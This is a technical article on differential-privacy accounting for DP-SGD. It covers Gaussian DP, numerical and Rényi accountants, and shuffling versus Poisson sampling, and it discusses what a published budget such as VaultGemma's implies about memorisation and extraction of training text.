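# Gaussian privacy accounting for DP-SGD with tuned hyperparameters, and how much memorisation the budget bounds

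## What DP-SGD does and what memorisation means

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) trains a neural network while limiting how much any single training record can influence the finished model. It caps the size of each record's contribution to an update and adds random noise to the total. A program called the accountant then computes a privacy budget from the amount of noise and the length of training. Developers publish this budget with the model, usually as a pair of numbers, (ε, δ), where a smaller ε means a tighter limit on each record's influence.

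Suppose a hospital trains a language model on its clinical letters. The engineers train it thirty times with different learning rates and stopping points, then release the model that scores best and state ε = 2. A patient wants to know whether a stranger could extract the text of a letter from the model. The usual privacy calculation covers one training run, but the engineers chose among thirty. Papernot and Steinke (2021), in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, observed that practitioners often ignore the extra runs entirely. Even when all the runs are counted properly, ε limits how much probabilities can change, and what that implies about leaked text depends on the definition of a leak.

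In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) built on earlier noisy gradient methods to produce the version of DP-SGD that later work starts from, and tested it on small image classifiers. Google has since used DP-SGD to pretrain VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025, *VaultGemma*).

### One training step

Training adjusts a model's parameters θ to lower its loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the data. The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each step moves the parameters in the opposite direction. One step of DP-SGD on a dataset of N records works as follows.

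1. Draw a batch. Each record enters independently with probability q, the sampling rate, so the batch size varies around L = qN.
2. For every record in the batch, compute the gradient of the loss on that record alone.
3. Clip each gradient g to norm C by dividing it by max(1, ‖g‖/C). A gradient no longer than C stays as it is. A longer one keeps its direction and shrinks to length C.
4. Sum the clipped gradients and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC, drawn separately for every parameter.
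5. Divide by L, multiply by the learning rate η, and subtract the result from θ.

In symbols, with ḡᵢ for the clipped gradient of record i:

$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{L}\Big(\sum_i \bar g_i + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 C^2 I)\Big), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\tilde g$$

In a model with two parameters and C = 1, a gradient of (3, 4) has length 5, so clipping scales it to (0.6, 0.8). A gradient of (0.3, −0.4) has length 0.5 and stays unchanged. Their sum is (0.9, 0.4), and with σ = 4 the noise in each coordinate typically has size 4, so this update is almost all noise. With a thousand records whose gradients roughly agree, the sum would have a length in the hundreds and the same noise would hardly matter.

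DP-SGD has to clip each record's gradient before summing the gradients. Nothing limits the size of a neural network's gradient in advance, so without clipping, one unusual record could shift the sum by any amount, and no fixed quantity of noise would hide it. DP-SGD also adds noise at every step. Abadi and colleagues considered the simpler option of adding it once to the finished weights, but rejected it because nobody has a useful bound on how much those weights depend on one record, and noise large enough for the worst case would make the model useless.

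### What the settings do

Raising the noise multiplier σ improves privacy but reduces accuracy. A low clipping norm C distorts the sum by shrinking the largest gradients, while a high C adds more noise, because the noise scales with C. Larger batches reduce the noise, whose standard deviation is σC/L after the sum is divided by L, but they also raise q, so each record is used more often and the privacy loss per step increases. More steps give the model more chances to learn, but each step uses the data again and adds to the total privacy loss.

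The learning rate η sets how far each step moves. Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026) point out in *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* that it scales signal and noise by the same factor, so it cannot improve the ratio between them. This matters most for large models. DP-SGD adds noise to every parameter's gradient, so the total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of parameters. For VaultGemma, with σ ≈ 0.614 and a billion parameters, that length is roughly 19,400 times C in each step. The sum of about 518,000 clipped gradients could in principle reach 518,000 times C, but real gradients point in many directions and largely cancel. Wang and colleagues treat noise that outweighs the signal as inevitable in large models, but add that training can still produce something useful.

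Of these five settings, only σ, the number of steps and the sampling rate enter the accounting. Developers choose σ from the target budget and the other two settings, as *Re-examining low-rank adaptation for private LLM fine-tuning* (2025) sets out. The learning rate does not enter because it acts on a gradient that is already noisy. C does not enter because the noise is σ times the largest contribution a record can make, whatever C is.

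So an engineer can try twenty learning rates and the accountant returns the same ε for every run. Such searches are routine. To find a good learning rate for VaultGemma, Sinha and colleagues trained seven models for each combination of model size and noise level, fitted a parabola to the seven final losses, and took its lowest point. Their report lists ε = 2.0 beside the final run's settings: 100,000 steps, an expected batch of 517,989 sequences, and the σ above.

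### Neighbouring datasets

The privacy guarantee compares the results of training on two neighbouring datasets, which differ in one record. The privacy unit is what counts as a record, which may be a single sequence of text, a document, or everything one user wrote. Researchers use three different rules for how the one record may differ.

Under add-or-remove, which Abadi and colleagues used, one dataset has a record that the other lacks. Under replace-one, the datasets have the same size, and one record is replaced with any other. Under zero-out, which VaultGemma's budget uses, a real record is replaced with a blank one whose gradient is always zero. According to *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025), zero-out is attractive because its meaning stays close to add-or-remove while the dataset size stays fixed. Under add-or-remove, the size is itself private,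 which complicates the analysis.

The meaning of a given ε depends on the rule for how neighbouring datasets differ. Removing or blanking a record changes the clipped sum in a training step by at most C. Replacing it with another record can change the sum by 2C, because the new gradient may point in exactly the opposite direction. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023) therefore describes a replace-one guarantee as about twice as strong as the other two at the same ε. Two published budgets are comparable only if they use the same rule and the same privacy unit.

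### The definition of (ε, δ)-differential privacy

Let M be a randomised training algorithm. It is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

In words, the probability of any outcome when the record is in the data is at most e^ε times its probability when the record is out, plus δ. The same holds with the two datasets exchanged. The probabilities are over the randomness in training, which comes from the draw of the batches and the noise. Training must be random because an algorithm that always gives the same output for the same data can meet the condition only if it ignores the data.

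VaultGemma's budget is ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Suppose a sentence in one record is predictable enough that training without the record has a 1% chance of producing a model that finishes it correctly. Since e² is about 7.39, training with the record has at most a 7.39% chance of doing so, plus a negligible δ. This limit is relative to the chance without the record, so if any competent model would finish the sentence correctly, the limit permits a chance close to 100%, and a correct completion reveals little about the record.

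The δ term allows for some failure of the privacy guarantee. Ponomareva and colleagues explain how small it should be with a worst case in which the algorithm fully exposes each record with probability δ. With a million records and δ = 10⁻⁵, that would expose ten records on average, which is why the usual advice is to keep δ far below one over the number of records. Gaussian noise fails more gradually, since for any smaller δ the guarantee still holds at some larger ε.

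The definition assumes a very capable adversary. Abadi and colleagues allow for someone who knows the whole training procedure, has the model's weights, and controls some or even all of the other training records. Equivalently, the guarantee limits how low the error rates can be for someone guessing which of the two datasets was used in training. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal, 2025) explains this reading, and Gaussian accounting starts from it, using trade-off functions and μ-GDP.

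### Post-processing

If a mechanism M is (ε, δ)-differentially private, anything computed from its output without using the data again is private at the same ε and δ. This property, called post-processing, lets developers pass the noisy gradient to a more elaborate optimiser such as Adam without increasing ε or δ. Attacks on the trained model are also post-processing, so a person who has the weights can prompt the model a million times, fine-tune it on other text or compare it with other models without weakening the bound on what they can conclude about a record.

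A second training run on the same letters uses the data again, so it adds to the privacy loss. The simplest rule for composition, the combined privacy loss of several computations on the same data, is to add up their ε's and δ's. Suppose the hospital's engineers train thirty models, each with ε = 2, and choose the best by scoring them on letters kept out of training. The choice is post-processing of all thirty models, so its privacy budget is that of the whole set, ε = 60 by simple addition. The post-processing property doesn't justify reporting only the winning run's ε of 2. A factor of e⁶⁰ rules out practically nothing, but sharper analyses of the choice give far smaller figures.

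### Forms of memorisation

The inequality holds for every outcome S, so applying it to leaked text requires specifying which outcome counts as a leak. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists around ten definitions of memorisation. The comparison of budgets with attacks mainly uses three of them, together with membership inference, which tests only whether a given example was in the training data.

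Membership inference is deciding whether a given record was in the training data, when the attacker already has its full text. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes the simplest version, which relies on the tendency of models to have lower loss on text they were trained on. Suppose a model's average loss per token is 1.8 on a clinical letter and about 2.6 on comparable letters written after training. The attacker guesses that the first letter was in the training data. Some texts are easy to predict even if the model never trained on them, so stronger attacks correct for this by training reference models. Hayes and Shumailov (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran one of the strongest attacks on models of up to a billion parameters. It worked, but in practical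 settings it had less than a 70% chance of ranking a random member above a random non-member, compared with 50% for guessing.

Extraction recovers text the attacker does not have. In the most common test, the attacker knows how a record begins. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) calls a string extractable if a model that always picks the most likely next token (greedy decoding) reproduces it exactly, given the words that preceded it in the training data. If the data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the prompt "My phone number is" yields "555-6789", the number is extractable with four words of context. In the paper's experiments, the model had to reproduce 50 tokens, about 25 words.

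A model can complete a record correctly without having learned the text from that record. Carlini and colleagues sampled passages from the training set of a 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model, favouring heavily repeated text, and found that the model completed 40% of them. A GPT-2 model of similar size, trained on a different dataset, completed about 6% of the same passages. The passages GPT-2 completed were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and stock phrases. Any estimate of leakage therefore needs a baseline, the chance of guessing the text without a model trained on it.

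Greedy decoding also misses some memorised text because it tries only one continuation. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) gave the attacker repeated attempts with random sampling. If a single attempt produces the target with probability p_z, then n attempts produce it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p_z)ⁿ, and a record is (n, p)-discoverably extractable when that probability is at least p. In one of their examples, greedy decoding matched the first 36 tokens of a 50-token passage. The correct 37th token was only the second most likely, so greedy decoding chose the wrong one and never returned to the passage. Random sampling produced the whole passage with probability 16.2% per attempt. At that rate, the chance of at least one success is about 65% with six attempts and more than 90% with fourteen. An attacker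 seeking a card number can check each candidate elsewhere, so one success among many failures may be enough.

Counterfactual memorisation concerns the cause of a model's performance on a text. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it as the average accuracy on a document among models that trained on it, minus the average among models that did not:

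$$\mathrm{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}[\text{accuracy on } x \mid x \text{ in training}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{accuracy on } x \mid x \text{ not in training}]$$

If models predict 90% of a letter's tokens correctly after training on it and 30% otherwise, its counterfactual memorisation score is 0.6. To estimate this on real text, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of a dataset, so about 100 were trained on any given document and 300 were not. An old news report in capital letters scored 0.65. A formulaic article about stock options scored 0.04, because the data contained many near-copies with other company names, and leaving any one of them out changed little. A model may well reproduce the options article word for word, so text can be easy to extract and still have almost no counterfactual memorisation.

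Counterfactual memorisation resembles differential privacy, since both compare training with and without a record. But it averages over many random training sets, whereas ε has to hold for the worst pair of neighbours and for every outcome. It is much less closely related to extraction. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) proved in *Memorization Is Not Extraction* that neither limits the other, at least for the loss-based scores that practitioners use to estimate counterfactual memorisation. They constructed one model that memorises a record according to these scores, although attackers cannot extract it, and another that outputs a record in full when given a trigger phrase, although every loss-based score on that record shows no memorisation.

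## Gaussian accounting for one run with fixed settings

Gaussian accounting describes every combination of error rates an attacker can achieve when guessing which of two neighbouring datasets was used for training, whereas a single (ε, δ) pair gives only one limit on those rates. The calculations below assume the engineers fix the noise multiplier σ, the sampling rate q and the number of steps T before training starts.

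### Trade-off functions and μ-GDP

The attacker examines the result of training and answers "in" or "out" for one record. Answering "in" for a record that was out is a false positive, and answering "out" for a record that was in is a false negative. A useful attack has to do better than random guessing. For example, an attacker who ignores the model and answers "in" at random 10% of the time has a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 90%.

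Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, built a privacy definition on this trade-off. For a test φ with false positive rate α_φ and false negative rate β_φ, the trade-off function is

$$f(\alpha) = \inf_{\phi}\,\{\beta_\phi : \alpha_\phi \le \alpha\}$$

The trade-off function at α is the lowest false negative rate that any test can reach with a false positive rate of at most α. Random guessing gives the line 1 − α, which corresponds to perfect privacy. A lower curve means the datasets are easier to tell apart, so there is less privacy. A training algorithm is f-differentially private (f-DP) if the trade-off function never falls below f for any pair of neighbouring datasets.

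A single (ε, δ) guarantee is a special case, with the curve

$$f_{\varepsilon,\delta}(\alpha) = \max\left(\frac{1-\delta-\alpha}{e^{\varepsilon}},\; 1-\delta-e^{\varepsilon}\alpha,\; 0\right)$$

This curve consists of straight line segments. An algorithm such as DP-SGD satisfies a different (ε, δ) pair for every choice of δ, and each pair rules out a different region of the graph. Dong and colleagues proved that the full set of pairs, expressed as δ as a function of ε, is equivalent to the trade-off function, so an accountant can compute either one and convert it to the other.

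Gaussian differential privacy uses one particular family of curves. Imagine that the attacker receives a single number, drawn from N(0,1) if the record was out and from N(μ,1) if it was in. The best test answers "in" when the number exceeds a threshold. To keep the false positive rate at α, the threshold has to be Φ⁻¹(1−α), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A number with mean μ falls below that threshold with probability

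$$G_\mu(\alpha) = \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)-\mu\big)$$

An algorithm is μ-GDP if its trade-off function is never below G_μ. With μ = 1 and α = 10%, the threshold is 1.28, and the attacker misses Φ(0.28), or 61%, of the records that were in the training set and detects the other 39%.

One step of DP-SGD on the whole dataset is (1/σ)-GDP. Clipping limits a record's effect on the gradient sum to C, and the noise has standard deviation σC, so the record shifts the mean of a normal distribution by at most 1/σ standard deviations.

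### Composition and conversion to ε

If the steps of a run are μ₁-GDP, μ₂-GDP and so on, the whole run is μ-GDP with

$$\mu = \sqrt{\mu_1^2 + \mu_2^2 + \cdots + \mu_T^2}$$

Each step gives the attacker another noisy measurement of the same fact, and independent measurements combine this way. The rule is exact for Gaussian steps, and it still holds when each step uses the outputs of earlier ones, as in training. It requires the values of μ to be fixed in advance. If they depend on earlier outputs, the engineers need a privacy filter.

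To turn μ into the more familiar pair, choose δ and solve this equation for ε:

$$\delta(\varepsilon) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu}+\frac{\mu}{2}\right) - e^{\varepsilon}\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu}-\frac{\mu}{2}\right)$$

The table lists a few values, with the detection rates that the curve G_μ allows.

| μ | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | Most records detected at 1% false positives | Most records detected at 10% false positives |
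|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.4% | 21.7% |
| 1 | 4.4 | 9.2% | 38.9% |
| 2 | 10.0 | 37.2% | 76.4% |

The square root makes a large difference over many computations. If each of the hospital's thirty runs is 0.5-GDP, which is ε = 2 at δ = 10⁻⁵, all thirty together are 2.74-GDP, or ε of about 15, compared with 60 from adding the ε's. Simple addition gives a looser bound because it reduces each run to a single (ε, δ) pair before combining them. Dong and colleagues explain that no single pair can exactly describe the combination of two (ε, δ) computations, so an accountant does better to keep the whole curve until the end.

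### Sampling and the central limit formula

If every record took part in every step, a run with σ = 1 and 10,000 steps would have μ = √10,000 = 100, which gives almost no protection. DP-SGD can run this many steps and still protect records because each record is used in only a small share of them, and the attacker doesn't know which.

For one step, the effect is easy to write down. With probability q the record is in the batch and the attacker faces the curve f. Otherwise the batch contains no trace of the record and the attacker can only guess. The resulting curve is a weighted average:

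$$f_q(\alpha) = q\,f(\alpha) + (1-q)(1-\alpha)$$

With σ = 1 and a false positive rate of 10%, an attacker detects up to 38.9% of records when every record takes part, but only 10.3%, barely above guessing, when each takes part with probability q = 0.01. The 10.3% figure applies when the null hypothesis is that the dataset lacks the record. Swapping the two datasets gives a different curve, and the guarantee has to cover both.

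The averaged curve is no longer Gaussian, so the root-sum-of-squares rule does not apply to it directly. *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Bu, Dong and colleagues, 2019) uses a central limit theorem instead. The argument uses the privacy loss, which is the logarithm of how many times more probable an output is with the record than without it.

Measure everything in units of C, and let r be the probability density of the noisy sum under N(1,σ²) divided by its density under N(0,σ²). With sampling, the density ratio for one step is 1 + q(r − 1), and for small q its logarithm is close to q(r − 1). When the record is absent, r has variance e^(1/σ²) − 1, so the loss in one step has variance of about q²(e^(1/σ²) − 1). Over T steps the variances add up, and a sum of many small independent terms is approximately normal. Under μ-GDP the loss is exactly normal with variance μ². Setting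 the two variances equal gives

$$\mu \approx q\sqrt{T\left(e^{1/\sigma^2}-1\right)}$$

If q = 0.01, T = 10,000 and σ = 1, then q√T = 1 and √(e − 1) ≈ 1.31, so μ ≈ 1.31. At δ = 10⁻⁵, this converts to ε ≈ 6.0. An attacker who accepts a 10% false positive rate detects at most 51% of the records in the training set, and one who accepts 1% detects at most 15.5%.

Doubling the sampling rate weakens the privacy guarantee as much as quadrupling the number of steps. The formula's last factor is close to 1/σ for large σ, but it grows very quickly once σ falls below 1, reaching 3.6 at σ = 0.614 and 7.3 at σ = 0.5.

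Bu and colleagues compared the formula with the moments accountant, the method from Abadi and colleagues' original DP-SGD paper. On a handwritten-digit classifier with σ = 0.7, the formula gave ε = 5.07 and the moments accountant gave 7.10. They were too generous in treating the lower figure as a stronger guarantee for the same model, because the central limit theorem holds only in the limit of large T. For a finite run it gives an estimate of μ, which can be too low.

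### Where the formula fails: VaultGemma

VaultGemma's run, with σ ≈ 0.614 and a stated budget of ε = 2.0, shows how large the error can be. According to the *VaultGemma* report, the team cut the sequence length to 1,024 tokens to save computation, which allowed larger batches. The report does not give the number of sequences, but dividing its stated dataset size of 13 trillion tokens by 1,024 implies about 12.7 billion.

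The estimates that follow are new calculations from those figures and do not appear in the VaultGemma report. The sampling rate is the expected batch of 517,989 sequences divided by 12.7 billion, or about 4.1 × 10⁻⁵, so each sequence enters about four of the 100,000 steps. The central limit formula then gives

$$\mu \approx 4.08\times10^{-5}\times 316.2\times 3.63 \approx 0.047$$

At δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ this converts to ε ≈ 0.26, nearly eight times smaller than the published 2.0. An error in the inferred count is unlikely to explain the gap, because the formula gives ε = 2.0 only when μ is about 0.33, which would require a dataset of only 1.8 billion sequences.

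The formula goes wrong because the privacy loss is extremely skewed. In a typical step that includes the record, the loss is about 0.0001. Very rarely, the noise pushes the sum far in the direction of the record's gradient, and that one step is strong evidence that the record was in the training data. The normal approximation matches the variance of the total loss but ignores this long tail. With a standard deviation of 0.047, a total loss of 1.7 would be 36 standard deviations from the mean, which a normal distribution effectively rules out.

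The tail can be checked directly. Consider the event that, in at least one step, the noisy sum exceeds 4.88C in the direction of the record's gradient. Without the record, this has a probability of about 9.8 × 10⁻¹¹ over the whole run. With the record in the data, the probability is about 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The definition of differential privacy then requires

$$6.5\times10^{-10} \le e^{\varepsilon}\times 9.8\times10^{-11} + 1.1\times10^{-10}$$

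which holds only if ε is at least about 1.7. So the formula's 0.26 cannot be right for this sampling rate, while the published 2.0 is entirely plausible. The event is rare, but δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ makes ε depend on events that rare. At false positive rates of 1% or 10%, where the bulk of the distribution matters, the normal approximation does much better.

Like standard DP-SGD accounting, the calculation assumes that the attacker sees the noisy gradient at every step. Someone who sees only the final weights may learn less, but the published budget does not reflect this.

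Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Sharp Composition Bounds for Gaussian Differential Privacy via Edgeworth Expansion*, found the Gaussian approximation inaccurate when the number of steps is small or moderate and when the trade-off function is asymmetric, as it is with sampling. They corrected it with terms for skewness and higher moments. Tran, Koskela and colleagues (2026), in *f-Differential Privacy Filters*, simulated ten billion adaptive training runs at q = 0.1 and found that the approximation still understated the privacy loss. It remains useful for seeing how the settings interact, but a published budget needs an upper bound.

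### Numerical accountants

A numerical accountant computes the distribution of the total privacy loss and keeps the tail. For DP-SGD with fixed settings it works as follows.

1. Take the worst case for one step. In units of C, the noisy sum follows N(0,σ²) without the record and the mixture (1−q)N(0,σ²) + qN(1,σ²) with it.
2. Compute the distribution of the privacy loss for that pair and store it on a grid of evenly spaced values.
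3. Combine the steps. Privacy losses add, so the distribution of the total is the convolution of the T single-step distributions. The fast Fourier transform (FFT) turns convolution into multiplication, which means the accountant can transform the distribution once, raise each entry to the power T and transform back.
4. Read off the budget from the total loss Y, taken with the record present:

$$\delta(\varepsilon) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,1-e^{\varepsilon-Y})\big]$$

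For a run with σ = 1 and q = 0.01, the grid in step 2 has to represent many tiny losses and a few large ones. Rounding these losses to grid values introduces errors that could make ε too small. A pessimistic accountant avoids this by rounding every loss up to the next grid value. It also treats any loss beyond the end of the grid as infinite, which adds the probability of such a loss to δ. The resulting ε can be somewhat too large but never too small, apart from floating-point error.

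Errors from rounding up accumulate over the steps. With a grid spacing of 0.0001 and 10,000 steps, they could add as much as 1 to ε. Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz (2021) reduced this error in *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy* by rounding to the nearest grid value and then shifting the grid so that the average loss stays exactly right. The errors of different steps then mostly cancel, so a spacing of about 1/√T is enough for T steps, compared with about 1/T for the earlier method. A proven limit on the remaining error gives both an upper and a lower bound on ε. In their test with q = 0.001, σ = 0.8 and δ = 10⁻⁷, the two bounds nearly coincided over 2,000 steps, and the central limit formula gave values well below both.

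*Computing Tight Differential Privacy Guarantees Using FFT* (Koskela, Jälkö and Honkela, 2019) applied the transform to the sampled Gaussian steps of DP-SGD. *Tight Differential Privacy for Discrete-Valued Mechanisms and for the Subsampled Gaussian Mechanism* (Koskela, Jälkö and colleagues, 2020) supplied strict upper and lower bounds. *Computing Differential Privacy Guarantees for Heterogeneous Compositions Using FFT* (Koskela and Honkela, 2021) extended the calculation to steps that differ from one another. An engineer can therefore plan to lower σ halfway through training and still get a tight budget, as long as the plan does not depend on how training goes. For runs that do adapt, Tran and colleagues proved that composing the steps actually taken and stopping at a limit is not valid in general.

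Other approaches correct the normal approximation instead of replacing it. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) describes one of these, the saddle-point accountant, which reweights the loss distribution before applying the central limit theorem. The reweighting moves the centre of the approximation towards the tail, which determines δ. The paper classes the accountant as a recent method with precise analytical bounds.

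VaultGemma's budget comes from a numerical accountant in Google's open-source library, so it avoids the error in the formula. The accuracy of such accountants depends on what the attacker is assumed to be able to do. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, note that these accountants' results nearly match what attacks achieve when the attacker can choose the entire training dataset. An attacker who sees only the final model, trained on an ordinary dataset, may be far less successful than the budget allows.

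### Rényi accounting

Many published budgets come from Rényi accounting, which grew out of the moments accountant. It summarises the privacy loss by its exponential moments. For an order t above 1, the Rényi divergence between output distributions P and Q is

$$D_t(P\,\|\,Q) = \frac{1}{t-1}\log \mathbb{E}_{Q}\!\left[\left(\frac{P}{Q}\right)^{t}\right]$$

Rényi divergences add from step to step, so the accountant computes the divergence of one step at a range of orders and multiplies each value by T, the number of steps. It then converts the totals to an (ε, δ) pair, using the order that gives the smallest ε at the given δ. The simplest conversion is ε = D_t + log(1/δ)/(t − 1), where D_t is the total divergence at order t.

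The loss of accuracy comes from the conversion. For an algorithm whose trade-off function is exactly Gaussian with μ = 1.31, D_t is tμ²/2, and the simple conversion gives ε ≈ 7.1 at δ = 10⁻⁵, while the exact value is 6.0. Better conversions narrow the gap, but Gomez and colleagues cite proofs that some loss always remains.

The difference can be larger for sampled steps. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) reports the budget for one pass through the data in 10,000 steps with σ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶. A numerical accountant gave an upper bound of ε = 1.96, and a Rényi accountant gave 3.43. The central limit formula gives about 0.28 for the same settings.

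Rényi accounting thus errs on the safe side by overestimating ε, and its running time does not depend on the number of steps. It also extends easily to adaptive runs. For a run with fixed settings, though, the overestimate reduces the model's accuracy, because developers who use it add more noise than their budget requires. Gopi and colleagues estimate that cutting a computed ε from 2 to 1 could allow four times as many passes through the data within the same budget.

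### Publishing μ instead of one pair

A numerical accountant produces a curve of (ε, δ) pairs, but developers usually publish only one point on it. Gomez and colleagues argue that this hides most of the information in the curve. Their main example is an image classifier trained with σ = 9.4, q = 0.33 and 2,000 steps. At a 10% false positive rate, the full curve shows that an attacker can detect at most 61% of the records in the training set. The (ε, δ) pair at δ = 10⁻⁵ alone only limits the detection rate to 99.95%.

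They propose computing the trade-off function numerically and publishing the smallest μ whose Gaussian curve lies below it. Unlike the central limit formula, this does not assume that T is large. It also makes budgets easier to compare, because ε means little without its δ. For example, a Gaussian mechanism with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ (μ = 1.26) is more private than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵ (μ = 1.31).

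Gomez and colleagues measure how much a summary loses by its regret, the smallest κ for which shifting the exact trade-off function down by κ and left by κ puts it nowhere above the summary's curve. For the image classifier, the regret is 0.1% for publishing μ = 1.57, 21.7% for the single pair, and 20.8% for the complete set of Rényi divergences. If the regret is below 1%, the published μ overstates the attacker's greatest possible advantage (the detection rate minus the false positive rate) by at most two percentage points.

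(Their table of converted results gives μ = 1.3 for this classifier, but only 1.57 agrees with the 61% limit. The central limit formula gives 1.56 here, since with a large σ and a high sampling rate the privacy loss has hardly any skew.)

The fit is sometimes worse. Gomez and colleagues found that regret falls as σ or the number of steps T increases, while the sampling rate has no consistent effect. Their rule of thumb is that regret stays below 1% when σ ≥ 2 and T ≥ 400. VaultGemma meets the threshold for steps, but its σ of 0.614 is far below 2. A reader also cannot recover a valid μ from its published (ε, δ) pair, because a pair with δ above zero permits an algorithm that, with probability δ, exposes the record with no risk of a false positive, and no Gaussian curve with finite μ permits that.

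The extreme tail raises a further difficulty, even when the full curve is available. μ-GDP has to hold at every false positive rate, however small. Gomez and colleagues find μ by checking the corner points (α, β) of the accountant's piecewise-linear curve and taking the largest value of

$$\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha) - \Phi^{-1}(\beta)$$

Their appendix does not discuss what happens as α approaches zero. In that limit, sampling stops helping. The record enters every batch with probability q^T, and the steps together then shift a normal distribution by √T/σ standard deviations. This probability may be tiny, but it is fixed, and far enough out in the tail the larger shift outweighs any fixed factor. Strictly, then, no μ below √T/σ is valid for a sampled run. This lower limit is about 4.8 for the image classifier and 515 for VaultGemma.

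This has little practical effect for the image classifier, because its curve departs noticeably from μ = 1.57 only at false positive rates too low for any attack to measure. It matters more for VaultGemma, where the rare event described earlier, with a false positive rate of about 10⁻¹⁰, already requires μ of about 0.30, six times the value from the formula. A developer who publishes μ for a sampled run should therefore give the smallest false positive rate at which it holds. For a run like VaultGemma's, publishing the whole curve would be safer.

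### Poisson sampling and shuffling

All of these calculations assume Poisson sampling, in which every record enters every batch independently with probability q. Most training software instead shuffles the dataset, splits it into batches of equal size and goes through them in order, so each record appears exactly once per pass. Abadi and colleagues also did this in 2016, explaining that they assumed independent sampling "for ease of analysis".

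Engineers shuffle for practical reasons. Poisson batches vary in size, while compilers for machine-learning hardware generally expect fixed shapes and may have to recompile a program whenever the size changes. Drawing records at random from a dataset too large for memory is also slow. According to Chua and colleagues, most DP-SGD implementations shuffle; Opacus, a PyTorch library, is a rare exception that offers Poisson sampling. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024), an audit of DP-SGD with shuffling, also reports that leading implementations often shuffle but state the privacy budget for Poisson sampling.

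Chua and colleagues showed how misleading this can be. In the run with σ = 0.5 and 10,000 steps, the numerical accountant's bound of 1.96 applies to Poisson sampling, but with shuffling the true ε is above 10.99. A fixed batch order known to the attacker would give an ε of 10.997, so shuffling added almost no protection. More noise lowers both figures, but they still differ widely. At σ = 1.3, ε is below 0.031 with Poisson sampling and above 0.26 with shuffling.

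The fixed batch size is part of the problem, because the other records can reveal which batch holds the target record. Suppose that every other record contributes −1 to the sum in some direction, while the target contributes +1, or 0 if it is blanked out. A batch of 100 ordinary records sums to −100, while the batch with the target sums to −98, or −99 if the target is blank. Either difference helps the attacker find the target's batch and then test whether the record is real. Under Poisson sampling, batch sizes vary and each record is included independently of the others, so the other records don't reveal where the target is.

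This worst case uses gradients that real data would hardly produce, but it still invalidates the stated budget because a differential privacy guarantee must hold in the worst case. An attack on an ordinary shuffled run may well find little leakage, but the developer still could not claim ε = 1.96. Chua and colleagues found that shuffling has a smaller δ than Poisson sampling at sufficiently large ε, but the budgets developers publish often lie in the range where its δ is larger.

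Their first analysis covered a single pass through the data. In *Scalable DP-SGD*, Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024) extended the lower bounds to several passes and again found substantial gaps. They also proposed a practical way to run Poisson sampling on large datasets, using massively parallel computation to draw the batches.

VaultGemma uses a version of that remedy, truncated Poisson sampling. The software draws each batch by independent sampling, then brings it to a fixed size by adding blank examples if it is too small or dropping the excess if it is too large. The VaultGemma team did this while loading the data, rather than beforehand, and found that throughput stayed close to that of an ordinary pipeline. Padding made up less than 2% of each batch.

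Truncation departs slightly from the process that the accountant analyses, but at this scale it should almost never happen. If the expected Poisson batch size is 517,989 sequences, the standard deviation is about 720. A 2% margin would be about 10,000 sequences, or 14 standard deviations, so large batches need relatively little padding. In a small run, batches would often exceed the same relative margin, and the developer would have to choose between more padding and a larger δ.

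## Changing settings or the stopping point during a run

Engineers often adjust long training runs partway through. They may lower the learning rate when the loss levels off, raise the noise multiplier, enlarge the batches, or stop because the model no longer improves. Some of these changes leave the privacy budget unchanged, but others invalidate a privacy calculation that assumes fixed settings, even if the engineers look only at noisy results.

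### Learning rates and clipping norms

Ordinary composition lets each step use the outputs of earlier ones, as long as engineers fix σ, q and the number of steps T in advance. They can therefore choose the next learning rate based on the noisy gradients and weights seen so far without increasing ε.

DP-SGD applies the clipping norm C to the raw gradients before adding noise. Changing C during a run still uses no extra privacy budget if the engineers choose the new value from noised outputs and rescale the noise to keep the noise multiplier σ the same. If they double C without changing the noise, they halve σ, and the stated budget is wrong.

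Changing σ, q or T changes how much of the privacy budget the remaining steps use. If the engineers planned the change before training, the budget can already include it. A rule such as "lower σ when the training loss stalls" makes the process fully adaptive, because the amount of budget the next step uses depends on earlier outputs.

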